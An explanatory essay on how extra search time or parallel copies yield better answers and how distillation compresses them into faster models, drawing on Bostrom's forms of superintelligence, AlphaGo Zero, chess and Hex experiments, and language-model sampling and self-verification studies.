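# Turning speed and parallel effort into higher quality by search and distillation

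## Three ways to be more intelligent, and the claim that one can become another

A computer system that spends longer on a problem, or works on it in many copies at once, often finds a better answer than it would give immediately. Engineers can then train a successor on those better answers, so that it gives them without the extra time or copies. The successor can then spend extra time to find better answers still. Game-playing programs have improved in this way since the late 2010s, and developers of language models now use versions of the same cycle. The cycle is also relevant to an older question in the theory of machine intelligence, which is whether a mind whose only advantage is speed or number of copies can make itself qualitatively more intelligent.

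### Speed, numbers and quality

The usual vocabulary for that question comes from chapter 3 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a short 2009 essay with the same title, Bostrom had already called human brain power arguably the chief limit on how quickly civilisation develops. In the book, he uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains, so chess engines and calculators, which far outperform people at only one task, do not count. He distinguishes three forms.

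A *speed superintelligence* can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means by several orders of magnitude. His example is a software copy of a human brain, which at 10,000 times biological speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Because the outside world does not speed up with it, such a mind gains most on work it can do inside a computer. At 10,000 times normal speed, a teacup falling from a table would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor.

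A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

Discoveries may not grow in proportion to the population. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, reported from his own counts that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blamed the limited attention that a scientific community has for new results. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and one who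 worked on graphene said that each publishable experiment had to be far more complicated than the last. The counts come from lists of notable advances, which may have room for only so many entries per century, so they are weak evidence for either explanation. They are still a reason not to assume that adding scientists produces results at a constant rate.

*Quality superintelligence* is the hardest of the three to define. Bostrom describes it as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", and explains it by comparing humans with other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, and no amount of training gives a chimpanzee complex language. The difference seems to lie in particular features of the human brain. Congenital amusia, which leaves otherwise normal people unable to recognise a simple tune, also suggests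 that some talents need dedicated circuitry that general processing power does not replace. A quality superintelligence would surpass humans roughly as humans surpass chimpanzees, perhaps because it had talents that no human has.

The reading-group guide illustrates the distinction with a baker, who may be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. It adds that collective intelligence seems to be more a means to the other two than a separate way of being better. A single fast mind can do the work of many slower ones by taking their tasks in turn, without needing to communicate. The reverse does not hold. For example, someone thinking ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could also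 vary its approach from one hour to the next.

### Direct and indirect reach

*Direct reach* is what a form of intelligence can do by its own thinking. Speed has the advantage in tasks with a long series of steps that each need the previous step's result. A collective does well when a task splits into parts that different members can work on and check separately. Bostrom gives no definite ranking, because so much depends on how fast the fast mind is and how much better the better one is, but he suspects that quality has the greatest direct reach. For example, Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and an office building full of hack writers might never produce its equal. The problems Bostrom would reserve for quality have many interdependent parts and no steps that can be verified separately, and they may require concepts that no human can form.

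In principle, a patient person with unlimited paper and time could solve any computable problem by carrying out the steps of a computer program by hand, even a program for a superintelligent mind. Bostrom accepts this but is concerned with what a system can achieve with finite memory and in reasonable time. Many people who could learn to follow such steps would, in practice, never have discovered general relativity.

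*Indirect reach* includes whatever a form of superintelligence could do by first building another form. Bostrom claims that the three forms have equal indirect reach because any of them could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two. A fast mind could therefore achieve whatever a quality superintelligence can by building one. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, provided that it can eventually build some form of superintelligence, though it would take longer.

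The claim leaves open how much time and effort the indirect route would take. It also assumes that a mind of human quality can design a mind of higher quality if it works for long enough, which a sceptic would dispute. Bostrom admits some doubt about whether a human-like mind could work for that long. It might go mad or fall into a rut over thousands of subjective years, and with a fixed number of neurons it would eventually have to forget one thing for every new thing it learnt.

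### Two routes from speed to quality

In Bostrom's argument, a fast mind studies brains and learning algorithms, tries out ideas, and designs a successor that works better. This research depends on understanding how minds work, and its experiments may have to wait for events in the outside world, which happen at the ordinary pace.

The training route needs no such understanding. A system works on ordinary problems with more time or more copies than usual, and its good answers become training material for the next version, which can have the same architecture. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains that the program chooses its moves by a search of 1,600 steps and trains its network to pick good moves without that search.

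The pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggested that language models would go the same way, in a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced. He was writing about o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. He thought much of the point of such a model was to generate training data for its successor. When the model reaches the right answer after many false starts, developers can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version. The comment describes the mechanism exactly, but it is an outsider's reading of OpenAI's plans and not evidence of how well the method works.

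In practice, each route can help the other. A model trained on its own best machine-learning research would presumably get better at designing models. But the two routes need different things to succeed, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### The argument in five premises

The case for the training route rests on five premises:

1. Extra time or extra copies give better answers than the system gives at once.
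2. Training can compress those answers into a system that gives them at the old cost.
3. Developers can repeat the cycle and gain something further each time.
4. Outside games, too, something reliably tells better answers from worse.
5. What accumulates is quality, and not merely stored speed.

If all five hold, the ceilings on speed, numbers and quality are not independent of one another.

An idealised example shows how much the gain depends on the premises. Suppose that each attempt a system makes at a certain kind of problem has an independent 20% chance of success, and that a checker always recognises a correct solution. Ten attempts at each problem would then solve 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of the problems. If training passed all of this on, the successor would solve 89% at its first attempt, with no more computation than one attempt took before, and ten attempts by the successor would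 solve almost all of them. In practice, attempts tend to fail together on the same hard problems, training loses some of what the extra effort found, and checkers make mistakes. Once a system solves every problem of a given kind, it also learns nothing from another round unless someone supplies harder ones.

Perhaps the strangest assumption is that a network can compress the results of a search. A search may look far ahead along thousands of lines of play, but the network that learns from it must reach its answer in a small, fixed number of steps. Eric Jang, whose background is in neural networks for robotics, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* that he had always found it mysterious how a ten-layer network could stand in for a computation that goes so deep into the game tree. This compression works in Go, but that does not settle how much of a long mathematical proof or a legal analysis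 a network could absorb in the same way.

Premise 4 conflicts with Bostrom's account of quality. The problems he thinks only a quality superintelligence could solve largely lack independently verifiable steps, and those are where a training cycle would have the most trouble telling good answers from bad ones. The training route could therefore work very well where answers are easy to check and still fall short of what Bostrom means by quality. There is also some doubt whether quality is distinct from speed, because Bostrom calls the line between them blurred in AI systems that do not imitate the brain.

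The conclusion is about ceilings, meaning the highest performance that one can reach by increasing one resource while the others stay fixed. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement) presents the opposing view. It assumes that, at any given level of intelligence, resources eventually limit how many copies can run, and the speed of light and the distance between atoms limit how fast they can run. It also supposes that technological progress by minds of limited intelligence would become very slow and perhaps level off, though it calls this an untested assumption. The five premises are consistent with the physical limits, but they imply that intelligence need not stay fixed while speed and copies increase, because some of the added effort can go into raising it. Where progress levels off would then depend partly on how much fast, parallel work went into training.

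### Policy, value, compute and Elo

A few technical terms make these claims precise enough to test. A *policy* is a rule, here usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each possible next move or, in a language model, to each possible next piece of text. The probability of action a in situation s is written π(a | s). A *value estimate*, v(s), is a network's prediction of how well things will turn out from s, which in a board game means who will win. AlphaGo Zero uses its policy to guide its search toward promising moves, and its value estimate to evaluate a line of play without playing it to the end.

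*Training compute* is the calculation that developers do once to make a system, and *running compute* is the calculation the system does each time it answers. If training takes T and each answer takes r, the total over N answers is T + N × r. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, scored 88% on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI test, and that a single task cost about $3,000 at the model's most expensive setting. The article also says that running costs were falling about tenfold a year, and cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, according to which leading laboratories would probably spend similar amounts on training and running their models. The training route increases T to reduce r. If an extra $30 million of training saved $3,000 on every task, it would pay for itself after 10,000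 tasks.

For games, researchers measure strength on the *Elo scale*, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76, which is about three games in four. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and one of 400 points gives 91%. After a set of games the player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E the expected one and K a constant, so that a player gains points only by doing better than the ratings predicted.

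Because the Elo scale can rate any player, researchers can enter one program twice, with one second per move and with ten, and measure how many points the extra time adds. They can also compare a network alone with the same network plus search. If a newly trained network without search matches the old network with search, training has captured the gain from search, at least against those opponents. An Elo rating describes results within one pool of players, so a program that has gained a thousand points against its own earlier versions may have gained much less against unfamiliar opponents.

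## Search: getting better answers from more time and more copies

Language models can turn extra time or extra copies into better answers, as the training route requires, in four main ways.

In *repeated sampling*, the model attempts the same problem many times and a checker picks the best attempt. The attempts differ because a language model chooses each piece of text partly at random. *Majority voting* also uses many attempts, but returns the most common final answer. In *revision*, the model checks its earlier answer for mistakes and writes a new version, sometimes repeating this several times. *Tree search* extends several partial lines of reasoning, scores them, and spends more effort on the promising ones. AlphaGo Zero uses one form, Monte Carlo tree search, on sequences of moves.

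Repeated sampling and voting need copies, and with enough processors, a hundred attempts take little longer than one. Revision needs serial time, since the second version cannot begin until the first is complete. Tree search needs some of both, because a program can explore many branches at once but must finish each step before extending it. A model can also use serial time by reasoning for longer before answering. One method in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) forces this by blocking the model's attempts to stop and adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning. In Bostrom's terms, the parallel methods use the advantage of a collective superintelligence, and the serial methods use that of a speed superintelligence.

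*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that increasing the test-time budget may not steadily improve performance for every method.

### Coverage

Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of being correct, ten attempts include a correct answer 18% of the time, and 100 attempts do so 87% of the time. Reaching 99% takes about 230 attempts.

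*Coverage*, or pass@k, is the share of problems in a set for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, researchers make a larger number of attempts, N, at each problem and count the correct ones, C. They then calculate the probability that k of the N attempts, chosen at random, include a correct one, which is 1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k), and average it over the problems. For example, if 2 of 10 attempts are correct, a random five include a correct one 78% of the time.

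In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models make up to 10,000 attempts per problem at mathematics and programming tasks. For almost every model, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as attempts were added. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

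In mathematics tests that grade only the final answer, some of the coverage may come from lucky guesses. On one such test, the tiny model Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% to 57%. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers and found over 90% of them sound, but those came from a much larger model solving grade-school problems.

### Recognising a correct answer

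A hundred attempts with p = 0.02 contain two correct answers on average, but these are useful only if something can pick them out. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) state formally in *LLM-as-an-Improver* that a method that chooses from a fixed pool of answers can be right only when the pool contains a right answer, so its accuracy cannot exceed the pool's coverage. This holds whether or not the attempts are independent.

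A proof checker or a good test suite can come close to the limit, but voting may fall far short of it. If 2% of attempts give the right answer and 10% give the same wrong one, the wrong answer will usually beat the right one. More attempts make this more likely, because the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If the right answer is the most common, enough votes will almost always find it, even if only 30% of attempts give it.

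Brown and colleagues measured the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it on a set of mathematics problems. As Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 attempts to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When the researchers selected answers by voting or with a *reward model*, a network that scores them, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

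Better selection can help more than extra attempts. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models each write three programs for each of 100 programming problems. Each model then read its own three programs and chose one, and 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests from the problem statement raised this to 453. The maximum possible was 457, the number of cases in which at least one of the three programs was correct. Most of the original loss came from models that failed to return a usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases gave 437 correct submissions.

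### Why copies fail on the same problems

Putting a model's average success rate into the coverage formula gives too high a figure when success rates vary between problems. Suppose that half the problems in a set have p = 0.04 and the other half have p = 0, so p averages 0.02. Using this average, the formula predicts that a hundred attempts at each problem would cover 87% of the set. They would actually cover 49%, and no number of attempts would cover more than half.

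Copies of a model share the same training and weights. Random sampling leads them to try different approaches, but no copy can produce an idea the model lacks. When Brown and colleagues tested the Pythia models on competitive programming problems, none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training had included little code.

Even two runs of a model can overlap more than they would if every problem were equally hard for it. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs. If its chances had been equal on every problem, it would have solved about eleven different problems across the two runs, but it solved eight.

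How fast coverage grows across a set of problems depends on how many have success rates close to zero. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success rate p below about 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves the exact version, in which −log(coverage) falls in proportion to k^(−b) if and only if the success rates have this distribution near zero. Halving the unsolved share takes about four times as many attempts if b = 0.5 and about sixteen times as many if b = 0.25.

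### Parallel and serial effort

One alternative to parallel attempts is to spend the computation on improving a single answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues for this because, once parallel attempts have solved the easy problems, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more computation. In principle, revising should also work at least as well as starting again, because the model has access to its earlier attempts.

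In practice, revising an answer repeatedly often does worse than making independent attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with chains of revisions on 30 contest mathematics questions and 167 programming problems. Independent attempts did better for the same number of solutions, and taking a vote over the answers in a chain did not close the gap. Long inputs did not seem to be the cause, since adding 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of irrelevant code to the question left accuracy unchanged.

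The main cause seemed to be a lack of variety. When they could see earlier solutions, the models reasoned much less and often repeated themselves. One gave the answer 147 in both its seventh and eighth versions, with nearly the same argument, when the right answer was 735. Because the models reasoned less when revising, they used less computation per solution, so comparing equal numbers of solutions somewhat favours independent attempts. The models also date from 2025.

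Revision did better with better information. When Gu and colleagues gave the models error messages from the full set of tests, including tests a programmer would not normally see, revision caught up for two of three models. Tomihari and Ichikawa had models use their own criticisms to write repaired answers and one fresh solution, then choose again. This solved some programming problems on which all five original attempts had failed, which selection alone could not have done. The overall gains were modest, with a maximum of four percentage points. The method beat selection alone in nine of 16 comparisons and lost in three.

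Revision can also spoil correct answers. Suppose a model's first answers have accuracy a, and revision corrects a fraction r of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction d of the right ones. Yang and colleagues show that accuracy then changes by (1 − a)r − ad, so revision helps only if a is below r/(r + d). If r is 20% and d is 5%, revision raises accuracy when a is below 80% and lowers it when a is above 80%.

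In Yang and colleagues' experiments, revision made little difference to mathematics and programming scores. But on 160 tasks that involved operating apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 without revision and only 55 when it reviewed its work after every two steps. Parallel effort is also harder to use on such tasks, because an action may change the environment and the model cannot simply discard a bad attempt. The researchers therefore had models compare several plans and carry out one, which lowered the average score. However, two of the five models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the result is weak evidence of how well a working version would do.

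Parallel and serial effort can also work together. In *PaCoRe* (2026), many copies reason at once, the program condenses their findings into short messages, and the next round of copies starts from those messages. The model can therefore use millions of tokens of reasoning on one problem without exceeding the amount of text it can read at once. Its developers report that a small model they trained to work this way outscored GPT-5 on a 2025 mathematics contest. On programming problems, a similar model without that training gained little from extra computation, which suggests that combining the work of copies is partly a skill a model has to learn.

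Whether extra effort can make up for a weaker model depends on the models and their prices. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that at least one of five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct succeeded on 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. In the 2026 experiments, Yang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, solved 57 of 60 mathematics problems at about 10 cents each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with three attempts and a judging step, solved 52 at about 18 cents each, or 9 cents at the off-peak price. Flash solved 99 of 100 programming problems without extra effort, so search could add at most one more.

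### Sixty-eight open problems

Unsolved mathematics leaves much more room for improvement, and a proof checker can settle which attempts are correct. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 conjectures from Paul Erdős's collected problems, all still unsolved in August 2026. To solve one, a model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

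Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Astra's successes were concentrated on a few conjectures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that 14 of 20 attempts succeeded on the five conjectures Astra solved, while all 172 attempts at 56 others failed. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, 14 in 192, Astra would have solved about a dozen of the 61 conjectures rather than five. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, roughly 2% of the total spent.

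The extra solutions also do not show how much repetition helped on its own, because the successful attempts at all three cost more than $300. Astra had already disproved one of them during the benchmark run, when a pricing error let it spend $405, but that solution did not count. The other two each took three attempts to produce one proof, at $363 and $617, so repetition and a larger budget may both have helped.

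A conjecture that one model repeatedly failed to solve could still be solvable. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved by someone, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. At least five of these were among the 56 that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve.

Search can find answers that a model would rarely give at its first attempt, but it leaves the model unchanged. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish it on these grounds from learning, which changes the model's state more durably. Unless someone stores the result or trains the model on it, the next search starts over. Astra disproved one of the Erdős conjectures in six separate attempts, finding an argument from scratch each time at a cost of $47 to $271.

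## Distillation: compressing search into a faster system

*Distillation* trains a system (the student) to directly give the answers that a more compute-intensive procedure (the teacher) produced. When the teacher is a search, the student can answer without repeating it. This is called *amortized search* because the computation spent on searching during training is spread over every later use.

Premise 2 is that training can teach a system to give the better answers found by search while using no more compute per answer than before. Evidence from chess partly supports this. Student models keep much of their teachers' strength, but they lose the most in positions that need exact calculation several moves deep.

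### The distillation loss

Suppose that a search examines three legal moves in a position s and gives them 70, 20 and 10 of its 100 visits. These shares, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, form the target, π_search. The student's policy π currently gives the same moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The *cross-entropy loss* measures the mismatch:

L(s) = −Σ_a π_search(a | s) ln π(a | s).

The loss here is −(0.7 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.1 ln 0.3), or about 1.39. If training changed the student's probabilities to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the loss would fall to 0.82. The minimum is 0.80, which the student reaches by matching the target exactly. This minimum is above zero because the target divides its weight among three moves.

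In a standard network, each training step changes a move's score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. That difference is +0.5 for the first move, so its score rises, and −0.3 and −0.2 for the others, so theirs fall. The target doesn't include the lines of play that produced the visit counts, so the student must develop a quicker way to predict the search's result.

### New positions

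A table of search results would also give instant answers, but only for positions that had been searched. A network uses the same weights for every position, so training on one position affects its output for others. Changes that help in many positions build up over training, while later examples tend to undo changes that help in only one. For example, a pinned knight occurs in many positions that differ in their other pieces. Weights that respond to the pin can improve the student's play in all of them, including positions it has never seen.

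Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this on a large scale in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. The chess engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. Producing all 15.3 billion estimates would have taken 8,864 days, or about 24 years, without parallelization.

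The researchers then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and used a cross-entropy loss to teach each network to predict the right bin. To choose a move, the network scores every legal move once and plays the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's replies.

The training set had about 57 estimates for every parameter of the largest network, which left little room to store them individually. About 14.7% of the positions in a test set from games played later had also appeared in training, mostly positions from early in the game. Only 1.33% of the starting positions of 10,000 chess puzzles had appeared in training, yet the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, getting every move right in each.

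Generalization was weaker in less familiar positions. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces before the game, the rating of a smaller network with 9 million parameters fell from 2054 to 1539.

### How close the student came

Ruoss and colleagues compared their largest network with its teacher and with two programs that learn from self-play, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. Both self-play programs can play from their policy networks alone or with a search of 400 simulations.

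| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1777 | 56.1% | 4.5 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% | 4.3 ms |
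| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |

The student was about 27 times as fast as its teacher but 412 Elo points weaker, which means it would be expected to score about 9% in a match against it.

A better teacher might not have helped much. When the researchers gave Stockfish ten times as long per move and trained a 9-million-parameter network on the results, the network's puzzle accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. With the number of parameters fixed, adding layers stopped helping at about 16. Larger networks did better, but going from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 rating points.

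AlphaZero and Leela train their policies to imitate their own searches, and they too play much better with search than without it, by 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. AlphaGo Zero's network alone was also far weaker than the full program. These gaps reflect more than what training lost, because a better policy also makes the next search better.

The table also suggests a practical objection to distillation. Leela with search took only twice as long as the student and was 559 points stronger, so a smaller network that searches efficiently can be a better choice than a large one that answers without search. Ruoss and colleagues were not trying to build a competitive engine, and they describe their networks as impractically slow for computer tournaments.

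### The rating of 2895 against humans

The student also earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. This rating is on a different scale from those in the table, so it doesn't show that the student is stronger than its teacher. The table's ratings come from a tournament among programs, and the researchers fixed that scale by assigning the student 2299, its Lichess rating against other bots.

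Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. Humans often resign lost positions, whereas bots play on, which matters because the student sometimes fails to finish off a won game. Humans and bots on Lichess also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Finally, bots may punish the student's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do.

The student also had some help from Stockfish, which chose among the student's five best moves when both systems rated all five as almost certain wins.

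Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings are well above face-to-face ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits of classical chess. Engine rating lists use yet another scale. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a list that rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026.

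### Later networks and deeper combinations

Later students improved mainly because their designs suited chess better. The network of Ruoss and colleagues processed the board as a line of text, which puts opposite corners far apart even though a bishop can move between them in one turn. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) used a design that can learn how squares relate. Its network reached a rating of 2347 with a single evaluation per position, using about one-thirtieth of the computation of Ruoss and colleagues' network.

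In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela had played against itself with search. The network reached a rating of 2374 with a single evaluation and 2466 when it scored every legal move. Both teams set the earlier student's rating at 2299, so their ratings are roughly comparable, but the newer ones have a margin of error of nearly 40 points. Neither team included the searching teacher in its comparison. Leela with 400 simulations had reached 2858 in the 2024 tournament, so the remaining gap is probably several hundred points.

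A student network can still evaluate a position correctly when another program's search gets it wrong. Monroe and Chalmers describe a position that Stockfish evaluated as an easy win for one side after searching 11 billion positions. Their network gave a 76% chance of a draw and put 93% of its policy on the only drawing move, and the game was drawn. The network had learnt from Leela's games and not from Stockfish, and its developers selected the example, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

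Forced checkmates show more clearly what the compression loses. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer network on positions where the player to move can force mate within a given number of moves:

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without search | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The network solves fewer of the longer mates mainly because the first move gets harder to find. Longer mates also need more correct moves in a row, but that explains little of the decline. If every move were as reliable as in a mate in one, the network would solve over 99% of mates in five. If the position after the first move is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the network finds a correct first move in only about three-quarters of mates in five.

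A fixed number of layers may be too few for some of these calculations, and theorists have proved that some long computations have no short equivalent. But part of the loss comes from how the network orders its top candidate moves. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, it ranked the correct move second.

Miłosz and colleagues attribute this partly to the training target. Visit counts record how often the search explored each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. When the student plays alone, its own moves also lead to positions that differ from those in its training data.

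They therefore trained the network further on games it played against itself without search, rewarding it for results. Accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%, but the best rating gain was only about 17 points. The researchers warn that even this gain is probably inflated because they chose the best of many versions. A version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but lost about 260 rating points. Success on puzzles is therefore an unreliable measure of how much playing strength a student has gained.

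### An exchange rate in Hex

If distillation works, a system with more training should need less search to play equally well. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training.

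On these boards, an existing program called MoHex plays perfectly, so Jones could set perfect play at zero on the Elo scale. His best models matched MoHex, and on the 9×9 board a model could reach that level after just under three hours of training on a single graphics card. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice as much training compute as its opponent would win roughly two games in three.

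Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes (positions examined) per move. On the 9×9 board, ten times the training compute cut the compute needed per move for the same strength by a factor of about 15. If a model needed 225 units of compute per move, a model with ten times the training would need about 15, and one with a hundred times the training would need about 1. The saving stops at one node per move, since the program must evaluate the network at least once.

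As the search grew, each snapshot's strength rose and then levelled off, so a weak network could not make up for its lack of training by searching more. This limit applies to moderate amounts of search, because an exhaustive search would in principle play Hex perfectly with any network.

The rate compares proportional changes, not equal amounts of calculation. In the earlier formula for total compute, T + N × r, raising training compute from T to 10T adds 9T and saves 14/15 of r on every move, so it lowers the total only when N exceeds about 9.6 × T/r. If the original training used as much compute as a billion moves, the program would have to play about 9.6 billion moves before the extra training reduced total compute.

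Jones had expected improving play to take much less compute at run time than in training, so he was surprised by how easily one could replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training must find a single set of weights that works across all the positions the player may meet, including many that never arise in a particular game. Generalization makes this feasible because each training example improves play in many positions.

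The exchange rate comes from one simple game on small boards. Jones also varied network size and training length, so the experiment measures the value of training compute in general and does not isolate the effect of imitating searches. There is no reason to expect the same ratio in chess or mathematics.

### Checking once or at every use

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because developers can use the same checking procedure to choose either training examples or answers when someone asks a question. Lee and Liang (2026) tried both in *Self-Verified Distillation*, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

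For each training question, the model wrote eight solutions and checked them itself. It tried to reconstruct the question from each solution, looked for factual and logical errors, and judged whether the answer was correct. It repeated each check five times, and a solution had to pass every time. The researchers trained the model on the solutions that passed, without using outside answers or a stronger teacher.

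The alternative used the same procedure on each test question and returned a solution that passed. This takes up to eight calls to write solutions and 160 to check them, or 168 in all, while the trained model needs one. On two mathematics contests, the percentages of questions answered correctly were:

| Model size | Contest | Original model, 1 call | After training, 1 call | Checking at each use, up to 168 calls |
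|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | AIME 2026 | 9.7 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| 0.6 billion | HMMT | 6.7 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| 4 billion | AIME 2026 | 59.3 | 69.3 | 68.0 |
| 4 billion | HMMT | 39.3 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| 8 billion | AIME 2026 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 67.7 |
| 8 billion | HMMT | 42.3 | 48.7 | 47.0 |

Training did better in five of the six comparisons, but most of the differences are too small to make either method a clear winner, as each contest has only about 30 questions. The more important result is that one call did about as well as 168. Unlike the chess students, these models roughly matched the procedure that produced their training data. One possible reason is that training could draw on thousands of other questions, whereas checking at test time could use only the model's attempts at the current question.

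The mathematics training set started with 53,125 questions, so building it took up to about 8.9 million calls. Each later question takes up to 167 fewer calls. The calls avoided match those used to build the set after about 53,000 questions, not counting the computation for the training step.

The 4-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 8.4 points on the two mathematics contests. The abstract gives 16.7 because it adds the two gains together. Filtering the solutions mattered. When Lee and Liang trained the same model on all its programming solutions without checking them, it did worse than before the training. In mathematics, asking the model only whether each solution was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the full set of checks.

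A single call still takes time because the trained model reasons in writing before it answers, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Training removed the need for extra attempts and separate checks, which are mostly parallel effort, but the model still has to reason serially from scratch for every question.

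## Repeating the cycle: expert iteration in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

One round of search and distillation can give a system better answers without using more compute per answer. Premise 3 is that another round can start from those better answers and improve on them. The clearest evidence for this comes from board games.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named the repeated cycle *expert iteration*. It has an *expert*, which is a slow tree search, and an *apprentice*, which is a fast neural network. Each round has three steps:

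1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records which moves it prefers.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those preferences, and then guides the expert's search in the next round.

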